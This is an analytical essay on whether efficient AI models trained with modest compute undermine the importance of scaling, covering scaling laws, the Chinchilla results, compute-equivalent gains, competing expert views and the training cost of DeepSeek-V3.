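# Do strong AI models trained on modest compute show that scaling is not the only route to progress?

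## Training compute, scaling laws and what counts as a surprise

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). In 2025 it released gpt-oss-20b, which has roughly a ninth as many. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the two models took the same amount of computation to train, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 academic subjects.

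In other cases the better model used several times less computation than its rival. Such results matter because many forecasts of AI ability start from how much computing power developers will be able to buy. If better methods or better training text can substitute for more computing power, those forecasts may be off. But two scores on one exam are far from enough to support that conclusion, and drawing it requires some care about what people are measuring.

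### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Outsiders often do not know the figure, but they can estimate it from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D (a token is a word or a fragment of one):

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the factor of 6 comes from. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more per parameter.

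For GPT-3 the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10²³ because it uses 174.6 billion parameters rather than 175 billion. Both figures leave out the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a passage to one another and typically accounted for less than 10% of the total compute in models of that generation.

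For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N in the rule should count only the parameters used for a given token. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists 37 billion such parameters for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, out of about 670 billion in total. The rule also covers only the main training run. It excludes failed attempts, side experiments and post-training (the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning).

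### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute, size and data. For a language model, this error is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law in each of compute, size and data when the other two are not limiting it. The exponent for compute was about 0.05.

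That exponent is very small. According to Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was visibly better than GPT-3, and each step took about 70 times as much compute.

Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, a small reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Taking the 0.05 exponent at face value, a recipe that cuts the loss by 5% at a fixed compute budget is equivalent to using 2.8 times the compute, and a fivefold saving corresponds to a loss less than 8% lower. A claim that a model matched its rival on a fifth of the compute can therefore describe a rather modest improvement at the training task.

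Scaling laws predict loss much more dependably than they predict what most people care about, such as whether a model can pass an exam or fix a program. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data on attempts to predict task scores from pre-training loss. A simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and on a few tasks larger models do worse.

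Pre-training loss seems to correspond to capability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenization, as long as the pre-training data stay the same, according to earlier work reported in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). That condition matters because developers often change their data. Two models trained on different text can have the same loss but quite different exam results, so a model that scores far higher than its training compute would predict does not necessarily contradict any scaling law.

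### Splitting a budget between size and data

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into model size. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this pattern and trained several of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

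Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind with over 400 training runs. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and plotted the final loss. Each budget produced a valley: too small a model lacked capacity, too large a model had seen too little text, and the best size lay in between. They also fitted all the final losses with a formula:

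loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. Minimising the sum for a given compute budget gives the best split between parameters and training tokens. All three of the paper's methods gave roughly equal growth in the two, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many of each. People usually remember the result as 20 tokens per parameter.

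Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference from the earlier results to how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Developers lower this rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run regardless of length. Losses measured partway through were therefore higher than a run planned for that length would have reached. Many of the earlier models were also very small, under 100 million parameters, and the curve relating the best model size to compute bends slightly at larger budgets.

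Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule on a single large model. DeepMind's existing flagship, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They calculated that the same amount of compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, would be better used on a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher (280 billion parameters) | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) |
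|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic exams) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower on four. It did worse on only four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. The comparison is unusually well controlled for this field, since one laboratory trained both models with nearly the same architecture and drew on the same body of text. However, Chinchilla had a slightly different optimiser, tokeniser and data mix. It was also trained on over four times as much text, which made its training data more likely to include the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the pure language-modelling scores. They also had only these two runs at full scale. Still,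 a gap of seven to eleven points on the broad tests is hard to attribute to such details.

By early 2022 there was already a much better model at equal compute. But the improvement came from correcting one of the scaling laws. The researchers had worked out the correction on small models and then confirmed it on a large one.

### Why small stopped meaning cheap to train

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of people also needs compute for every answer, in proportion to the model's size.

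*LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's models of that name, argued that although a large model may be cheaper to train to a given standard, a smaller one trained for longer will be cheaper to run. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added running costs to the formula and found that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They trained 47 models to check, and quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of the extra tokens at that extreme. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train a small model heavily, which applies when users will have it make many attempts at each question.

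In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) argued that the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 pushed laboratories towards models they could serve cheaply. He guessed from prices and serving speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, but said his GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

Developers have since gone far beyond 20 training tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) covers 257 models whose developers state both parameter and token counts. Among conventional models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those with under 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, for models anyone can download, the ratio grew by a factor of 3.1 a year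 from 2022 to mid-2025.

The effect on compute is easier to see when models are compared side by side. The last row applies the 6ND rule to the token counts in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). According to the report, every model in that Chinese family, including the smallest, trained on over 30 trillion tokens and then about 5 trillion more. The figures for the Llama models and Qwen2.5 come from Epoch AI's table.

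| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
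| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | about 35 trillion | about 20,600 | about 3.6 × 10²³ |

Qwen3-1.7B took more compute to train than GPT-3, although it has a hundredth of the parameters. Llama 3-70B is the same size as its predecessor and took nearly ten times as much compute. Anyone who concludes that compute no longer matters because a small model beat a large old one has probably compared parameter counts rather than training compute.

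Extra training on small models also distorts comparisons in the other direction. *UberWeb* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that the company's 3-billion-parameter model, trained with 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, outperformed a rival with 1.2 billion parameters and 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP on tests across many languages. The larger model therefore used about a tenth of the training compute. But the rival's developer had trained it on 28 trillion tokens, over 23,000 per parameter, which is far into diminishing returns. Better data presumably explains part of the tenfold difference, as the company (which sells such data) says, but part must come from the choice of a rival whose developer used training compute to keep the model small as well as to make it capable.

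### Measuring a gain

Researchers usually express an improvement in method or data as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old recipe's compute would have to grow to match the new recipe. Suppose recipe A needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and recipe B needs 2 × 10²³. The gain is 5. A model trained with recipe B on 10²⁴ FLOP should then be as good as one trained with recipe A on 5 × 10²⁴. That larger number is the effective compute, the actual compute multiplied by the accumulated gain.

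Epoch AI illustrates the idea with a graph of ability against compute. A better training recipe moves the curve to the left, and the gain is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves. Comparing two models trained with equal compute, such as Gopher and Chinchilla, gives only the vertical distance, which is the difference in ability. Converting that into a 5-fold or 10-fold compute gain requires knowing the slope of the curve, which must be measured with more training runs or assumed.

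The factor also depends on the test. Chinchilla and Gopher tie on PIQA, so the factor there is 1, which means no gain. It must be large on reading comprehension, and it is below 1 on the four MMLU subjects where Chinchilla did worse than Gopher. A single number for a recipe is therefore an average over the tests someone chose. It can also change as compute budgets grow, since some recipes help more at larger scale.

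### Surprising compared with what?

A capability surprise here means a model that performs clearly better than the prevailing trend predicted for its training compute. Whether a model counts as a surprise therefore depends on the trend it is compared with.

Whether Chinchilla's performance was a surprise depends on the prediction it is compared with. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for coming years, and their average was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, beating the later forecast more than a year early. The result was also a surprise under the Kaplan rule, which would have led a developer to expect the smaller model to be the worse use of the budget, but not under the fit that Hoffmann and colleagues had made beforehand.

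Methods improve every year, so the compute needed for a given score keeps falling, and a fair trend also has to include that fall. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed drops to a third each year. A model that matches a two-year-old rival with a ninth of the compute is then exactly on trend. A model that does so with a forty-fifth of the compute beats the trend by a factor of five, and only that factor of five needs a special explanation. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are five years apart, so ordinary yearly improvement may explain much of the gap between them, even though that gap looks startling against the 2020 trend.

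### Three claims

The claim that scaling is not the only route to progress can mean at least three things. The weak version is that inputs other than training compute also make models more capable. Chinchilla is enough to establish this, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it.

The substitution claim is that those inputs can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Any compute-equivalent gain above 1 supports this, but only for the score and level at which it was measured. It is still unclear how large the gains are, whether they hold across many kinds of task, and how much compute went into finding them.

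The independence claim is that frontier ability would keep rising at a useful rate if compute stopped growing. Chinchilla and gpt-oss-20b provide little evidence about this, because each shows what a better recipe can do with an amount of compute that somebody had already used. Developers who learned to train more efficiently also went on to use more compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes Meta's progress to both more compute and better data, and the largest Llama 3 model used almost fifty times the pre-training compute of Llama 2-70B. When recipes improve and compute grows at the same time, the record alone cannot show how much progress the recipes would have produced by themselves.

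## Four readings of the surprises

Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim. The disagreement is about why some strong models need only modest training compute, and whether efficiency would keep improving if developers stopped buying more computing power. One camp sees better methods as a second route to progress. A second thinks efficiency improves every year and developers use the gains for larger training runs. A third thinks the experiments behind new methods also depend on compute, and a fourth attributes most of the improvement to training data. These explanations overlap, and some people hold more than one.

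### Better methods as a second route

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the Canadian AI company Cohere, set out this view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She was criticising new rules in the European Union's AI Act and a US executive order (since revoked) that subjected models to extra scrutiny once their training compute passed a fixed threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP in the Act and 10²⁶ in the order. She argued that the relationship between compute and ability changes too quickly for any fixed number to work, and that better optimisation had contributed as much to recent progress as compute had.

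Her best-known evidence compares small models with much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B "easily" outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, despite having 4.5% as many parameters. To show that these were not isolated cases, Hooker plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15%. Over the same period, a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one.

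That last trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plot compares the best small model with every large one, including the badly trained ones, and the score to beat kept rising. The plot shows that size guarantees nothing, as Hooker puts it, but not whether size still helps. In a 2025 lecture, *The changing space of optimization*, she acknowledged that the largest models rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between competing answers.

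Hooker also gives a reason why scaling should be wasteful. Training minimises the average error, so a network learns common patterns early, and a small network can learn most of them. The extra parameters and the later stages of training go largely to rare cases. In her lecture, she cites an experiment on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, in which researchers removed 90% of the weights after training and lost only about 3% in performance. She also cites her own group's finding that such losses fall mainly on unusual examples. She concludes that developers use an enormous amount of compute to learn a small slice of the data. She may be right, but that slice could be worth the compute, because it includes rare patterns such as obscure software faults, and people pay for models that can find them.

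In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker extended the argument from regulation to the direction of the field. She argues that scaling laws predict pre-training loss but little else that people care about. Mozilla Ventures, in *Everything Intelligent Adapts*, quotes her remark that accepting "emergent properties" (abilities that appear without warning as models grow) means admitting that scaling laws do not predict what is coming.

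Hooker accepts the substitution claim and comes closer than the others to accepting the independence claim. She thinks the next significant efficiency gain will probably need an entirely different architecture. She told Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, that most laboratories will not quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture". However, much of what she would do instead also uses compute. She favours using it when the model answers a question, for instance by sampling several answers and combining them, because she thinks each unit of compute adds more ability there than in pre-training. This argument supports moving compute from one stage to another, but it doesn't establish whether ability would keep rising if total compute stayed fixed.

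### What the small models cost to train

Hooker's comparisons count parameters rather than training compute. The table applies the 6ND rule to the token counts that the developers published.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 2 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
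| Llama-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Llama-3 8B took nearly twice as much compute to train as BLOOM, so a model like it can beat BLOOM without any new route to progress. This is particularly true because BLOOM's developers used only two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. Hooker's example was Aya 23 8B, for which Cohere does not appear to have published a token count, but an 8-billion-parameter model matches BLOOM's training compute at about 8 trillion tokens, roughly half of what Meta used for Llama-3 8B.

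The leaderboard trend has the same weakness. Small models improved quickly over those two years, but developers were also training them for much longer. Meta trained Llama 2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Llama-3 8B is nearly the same size but took almost nine times as much compute.

The comparison with Falcon supports Hooker better, since Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Better methods may have saved even more compute than that, because Meta trained its small model far past the most efficient ratio of tokens to parameters, while Falcon was close to it. But Llama-3 8B does not score higher on every test. On MMLU, the developers' published scores are about 70% for Falcon and 67% for Llama-3 8B. Chinchilla had already reached 67.6% in 2022 with less than a sixth of Falcon's compute. So Falcon seems to have performed poorly for the compute it used,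 and part of the apparent gain comes from comparing Llama-3 8B with a weak model.

Part of Hooker's case is still useful. One developer can use five times as much compute as another and end up with a roughly comparable model, so a FLOP threshold between the two would treat similar models differently. That supports the substitution claim at the level of these models, none of which was at the frontier. Her wider point, that no single number can predict what a training run will produce, also applies to the arithmetic above. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives an extreme case in which a formula based on compute alone would rate a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as highly as a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

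### An age of research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that researchers had spent 2012 to 2020 trying out ideas and 2020 to 2025 mostly enlarging one recipe (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Companies liked the recipe because more compute and data reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But the supply of text is finite. Sutskever also doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, although he is sure it would make a difference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case that fits his doubt, in which OpenAI discontinued its GPT-4.5 model even though the technical improvements were in line with scaling laws.

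His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first student and that more practice will not turn them into the second.

Sutskever cites precedents to support the claim that new ideas need only modest compute. He and two colleagues built AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, on two graphics chips. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips from 2017 for any one experiment, which he estimates is equivalent to about two of today's. But AlexNet supports the other side equally well, since it beat more conventional systems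 by a wide margin partly because graphics chips gave a neural network enough compute to work properly.

Patel pointed out that the transformer did not become famous at once. Researchers adopted it as it proved itself at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with fifty ideas and less compute than its rivals, would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and split the rest among many projects, so SSI, with its $3 billion, is closer to them in research compute than it seems. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever said it depends on what one does with the money. That may be right, but it leaves Patel's question open, because a small experiment can show that an idea works at small scale without showing that it will keep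 working at a large one.

Sutskever does not hold the independence claim. He thinks scaling is insufficient, not unnecessary. He describes the new period as an age of research "just with big computers", and he thinks much more compute helps anyone who wants to build the best system. In a later clarification reported by The Decoder (2025), he added that current methods will keep delivering improvements but that "something important" will still be missing.

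### Savings that pay for larger runs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the surprises need little special explanation. He wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%.

In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A 2x "compute multiplier", his term for a compute-equivalent gain of 2, halves each price. According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. His team estimated in 2020 that these combined to 1.68x a year, and by 2025 he guessed about 4x.

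Amodei expects developers to spend more on training as it gets cheaper, because a more capable model is worth so much more. They put the savings into training a better model, and then they raise the budget as well.

Amodei applied this to DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote. At 4x a year, an equally good model should cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be worse by a factor of about two on the same curve, so a model of its quality should cost about eight times less than the American models of a year earlier. He thought DeepSeek had saved less than that.

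These figures are rough. Nine months at 4x a year gives a factor of 2.8, which would make the expected saving closer to sixfold than eightfold. The factor of two is Amodei's own, and he said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, DeepSeek's reported $6 million for the training run would be a fivefold saving, less than either version of the trend predicts. His yearly rate also appears to include cheaper hardware. If so, it measures the fall in dollar cost and overstates the fall in FLOP. Applied roughly to the earlier comparison, 4x a year would explain a factor of about 2.2 over the seven months between Falcon 180B and Llama-3 8B, less than half of the fivefold difference. Falcon's weakness may account for the rest.

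Amodei explains R1 differently. He says developers occasionally start scaling something new, and the early gains are cheap. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was at that stage in January 2025, when spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge improvements. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models at the same time, if they already had a strong pre-trained model. He expected this to end quickly as everyone spent more. By November 2025, Sutskever was repeating hearsay that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, which is what we would expect if Amodei is right.

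Amodei accepts the substitution claim and puts a yearly rate on it. He still expects developers to need growing compute, since he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. But his numbers are also consistent with the independence claim. In his illustration, a tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a 4x yearly saving would add about 12 points a year on a flat budget, which most people would call useful progress. Anyone who rejects the independence claim has to believe that the savings would shrink if compute stopped growing.

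### Compute behind the methods

An older argument supports that view. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton wrote that AI researchers had for decades repeated the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems. These systems had some early success, then lost to general methods that could use more computation. *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) picks out the example of chess, where brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs based on human understanding of the game.

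Many researchers have had this experience, and some have written about it. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie recalls spending months at Oxford designing clever network structures by hand. In early 2021, a simple system with far more pre-training compute made them pointless. He then discovered that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made much the same case for computing power in a 1976 essay, "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence".

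Hooker objects that the bitter lesson does not explain why Falcon 180B performs worse than much smaller models. That is true, but Sutton was comparing kinds of method over decades and never claimed that the larger of any two models must win. Meta made Llama 3 better than older models by training the same general kind of network on far more text, not by writing in rules of grammar. An efficiency gain even supports Sutton's argument if the better method improves more with additional compute.

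Some gains do seem to be of that kind. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better architectures and training algorithms have steeper scaling laws, which means that the gain grows with the compute budget. Suppose that two recipes start level, and that loss falls with compute to the power of 0.05 under the old one and 0.06 under the new. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the old recipe needs about 4 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. After a millionfold increase, it needs about 16 times as much. A laboratory with few chips would see only a small part of the benefit, and might reasonably discard the idea.

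Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, added a second link in January 2025, responding on X to the excitement over DeepSeek. He wrote that he would not bet against compute in the long run, because it powers the experiments behind new algorithms as well as the final training run. On this view, the headline cost of an efficient model leaves out most of the money spent on making it efficient. Amodei makes a similar point about DeepSeek. The company reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and he says that firms use such spare capacity mostly for research and sometimes for larger models or failed attempts. Only part of the $1 billion counts toward V3, since the chips serve many projects over several years, but V3's headline cost of $6 million excludes the research into how to train it.

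Sutton and Karpathy can both accept the substitution claim for a single training run. They disagree with Hooker about the independence claim, but the argument so far does not quite refute that claim, because a laboratory whose supply of chips stopped growing could still run as many experiments next year as this year. Karpathy's point counts against continued progress only if good ideas become harder to find, or if researchers need ever larger runs to recognise them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) draws a more cautious conclusion from the bitter lesson: even if growth in scale slows, the most capable models will probably be those that can use large amounts of compute. That would decide which developer leads, whether the field as a whole was moving quickly or slowly.

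### Data as the hidden input

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, and Dwarkesh Patel suspect that much of the improvement comes from better training data, whereas the previous arguments all attribute it mainly to better methods. When developers adjust the architecture and learning schedule, they usually also filter their web text more carefully, add more mathematics and code, and commission or generate examples of the tasks they care about. If the new model then matches an old one with a fifth of the compute, researchers tend to count the whole factor of five as algorithmic progress.

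Compute figures do not measure data quality, since a token of spam takes as many operations to process as a token of a good textbook. Hooker's lecture gives direct evidence that the choice of data matters. Her group pruned pre-training text and found that a model trained on as little as 30% of the original data did better than one trained on all of it. She counts this in favour of a second route to progress, and in a sense it is one, since better text substitutes for compute. But it is a different route from a better algorithm, and it depends on someone continuing to find or make better text.

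Sutskever told Patel he had heard that every company has a team that builds new practice tasks for reinforcement learning. He suspects that these teams often draw, perhaps without meaning to, on the public tests on which the company wants its next model to do well. If models also generalise poorly, that would explain why they do so well on difficult tests and then make silly errors in ordinary work. A small model trained on the right practice tasks could therefore seem to need much less compute than a larger one when judged on those tests, but show much less of an advantage elsewhere.

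Holders of this view accept the substitution claim, since better data can clearly replace compute. The implications for the independence claim depend on how developers get the data. If experts write it, developers can improve their models without more chips for as long as they can afford the experts. If a larger model writes it, the compute is still needed, but it is used by another company or for another model. Karpathy argued that data is largely a product of compute in this way. Hooker lists training on a stronger model's outputs among the techniques that save compute, which is fair for the small model but leaves out the compute used by the stronger model's developer.

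### Where the readings part

Most of these people have a financial stake in the answer. Hooker has raised $50 million for a company betting on smaller, adaptable models. Sutskever has less compute than his rivals and needs research to be possible with less. Amodei was defending export controls on chips, and his company competes with DeepSeek. Willison (2024), in *19th December 2024*, quotes a warning by the researchers Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl that industry insiders have a record of saying what suits their commercial interests, so their views deserve less weight. Facts on which the readings differ are a better guide than these people's opinions.

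Part of the disagreement is about which compute to count. Hooker's reading holds only if the surprising models still used little compute after counting all their training tokens and any larger model they learned from. Karpathy expects the total to grow considerably once it includes the experiments. Amodei's reading requires a fairly steady yearly rate of efficiency gains, with the surprising models close to that rate. Several models far beyond it would be hard for him to explain, unless a new kind of training was producing early gains with little compute.

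Researchers could in principle test the data explanation directly by training an old architecture on new data and a new architecture on old data, then seeing which keeps the gain. If the explanation is right, compute savings should also be largest on tasks for which developers have collected practice material. A general improvement in method should produce more even savings, including in subjects and languages that nobody had targeted.

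The independence claim depends on how the gains vary with scale. If methods found on a few dozen chips work as well on small budgets as on large ones, as Sutskever's examples suggest, progress could continue for some time on a fixed supply of compute. If the important gains appear only in very large runs, then once compute stopped growing, the discovery of new methods would eventually slow too.

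## How much compute the surprising models used

Counting training tokens weakened several of Hooker's comparisons. The best-known surprises since late 2024 are general-purpose models that compete with the leading systems, and their developers vary widely in how much they have published. Outsiders can reproduce most of the compute calculation for DeepSeek-V3, but they have only estimates for GPT-5 and little more than the developers' word for the efficiency claims of 2026.

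### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule then gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get its well-known cost estimate of $5.576 million.

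Epoch AI examined the numbers in early 2025 and found it implausible that DeepSeek was hiding the true cost, as many people suspected it was. Anyone can download the model, so its size is easy to confirm. Multiplying the dimensions in the published configuration file gives 653 billion parameters for the largest component alone. The chip-hours are also more than sufficient. An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 2.664 million hours could have supplied 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The run needed only 23% of that, and Epoch was more puzzled by why it had cost so much.

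The number of tokens is harder to verify, since DeepSeek did not publish its training text. But 14.8 trillion is similar to the number used for other models of this scale. If the true number were twice that, DeepSeek would have had to use 46% of the chips' capacity to finish in the same chip-hours, which would be impressive for a model of this type. The company could have understated both the tokens and the hours, though Epoch saw no evidence of that.

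Some of the doubt came from how good V3 was for its compute. Epoch compares it with Llama 3 70B, which took around twice as much compute (1.9 times by the 6ND rule, 2.4 times by the figure in Epoch's table of models) and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch attributes the difference to improvements that Llama 3 70B lacked, mostly in architecture and perhaps also in data. A twofold saving on a model released eight months earlier is not very mysterious. Part of the saving may also come from Meta's decision to train a fairly small model on a great deal of text so that it would be cheap to run.

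The largest Llama 3 model, a more demanding comparison, has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly twelve times as much as V3. DeepSeek reported that V3's base model (the model before post-training) was the strongest available to download at the time, "especially in code and math", which would put it ahead of this Llama model too. The compute figures for both models are well documented, but DeepSeek chose the tests behind its claim about ability, and the factor of twelve probably overstates V3's efficiency advantage outside code and mathematics.

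The $5.6 million figure covers less than many readers assumed. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure includes only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It therefore excludes any failed attempts before the final run, as well as salaries. The post-training figure also omits the cost of training the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. A rental price spreads the cost of a chip over its working life, whereas buying 2,048 chips would cost around $41 million at Amodei's figure of about $1 billion for 50,000.

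When R1 brought these numbers to public attention in January 2025, investors sold Nvidia's shares, apparently because they expected developers to need fewer chips.

### How DeepSeek kept the cost down

V3's mixture-of-experts design did the most to reduce its compute. In a standard transformer, most parameters are in feed-forward layers, and every token passes through all of them. DeepSeek divided nearly every one of these layers into 256 small networks, called experts, plus one shared network that processes every token. A router scores how well each expert suits a token and picks the best eight, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to their scores. The other 248 experts do no computation for that token.

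If all 671 billion parameters had been used for every token, the run would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18 times as much. Such a model would presumably be better than V3, so the efficiency gain is probably less than 18-fold. The design also has drawbacks. The chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the rest sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, it lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

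Moving the data is a bigger problem. The experts sit on different chips, so the system must send each token's data to eight of them in every layer that has experts, then collect the results. Epoch estimated that sending the data out on the forward pass alone would take over 11 days if it all travelled through the slower links between machines. Collecting the results and moving data for the backward pass could push the total past the 55 days that the whole run took. DeepSeek allowed each token to go to at most four machines, used the faster links inside each machine for the last step, and scheduled the work so that chips calculate while data are in transit. These measures reduce the time that chips spend waiting, but not the number of operations. Even with them, the chips worked at only 23% of their capacity.

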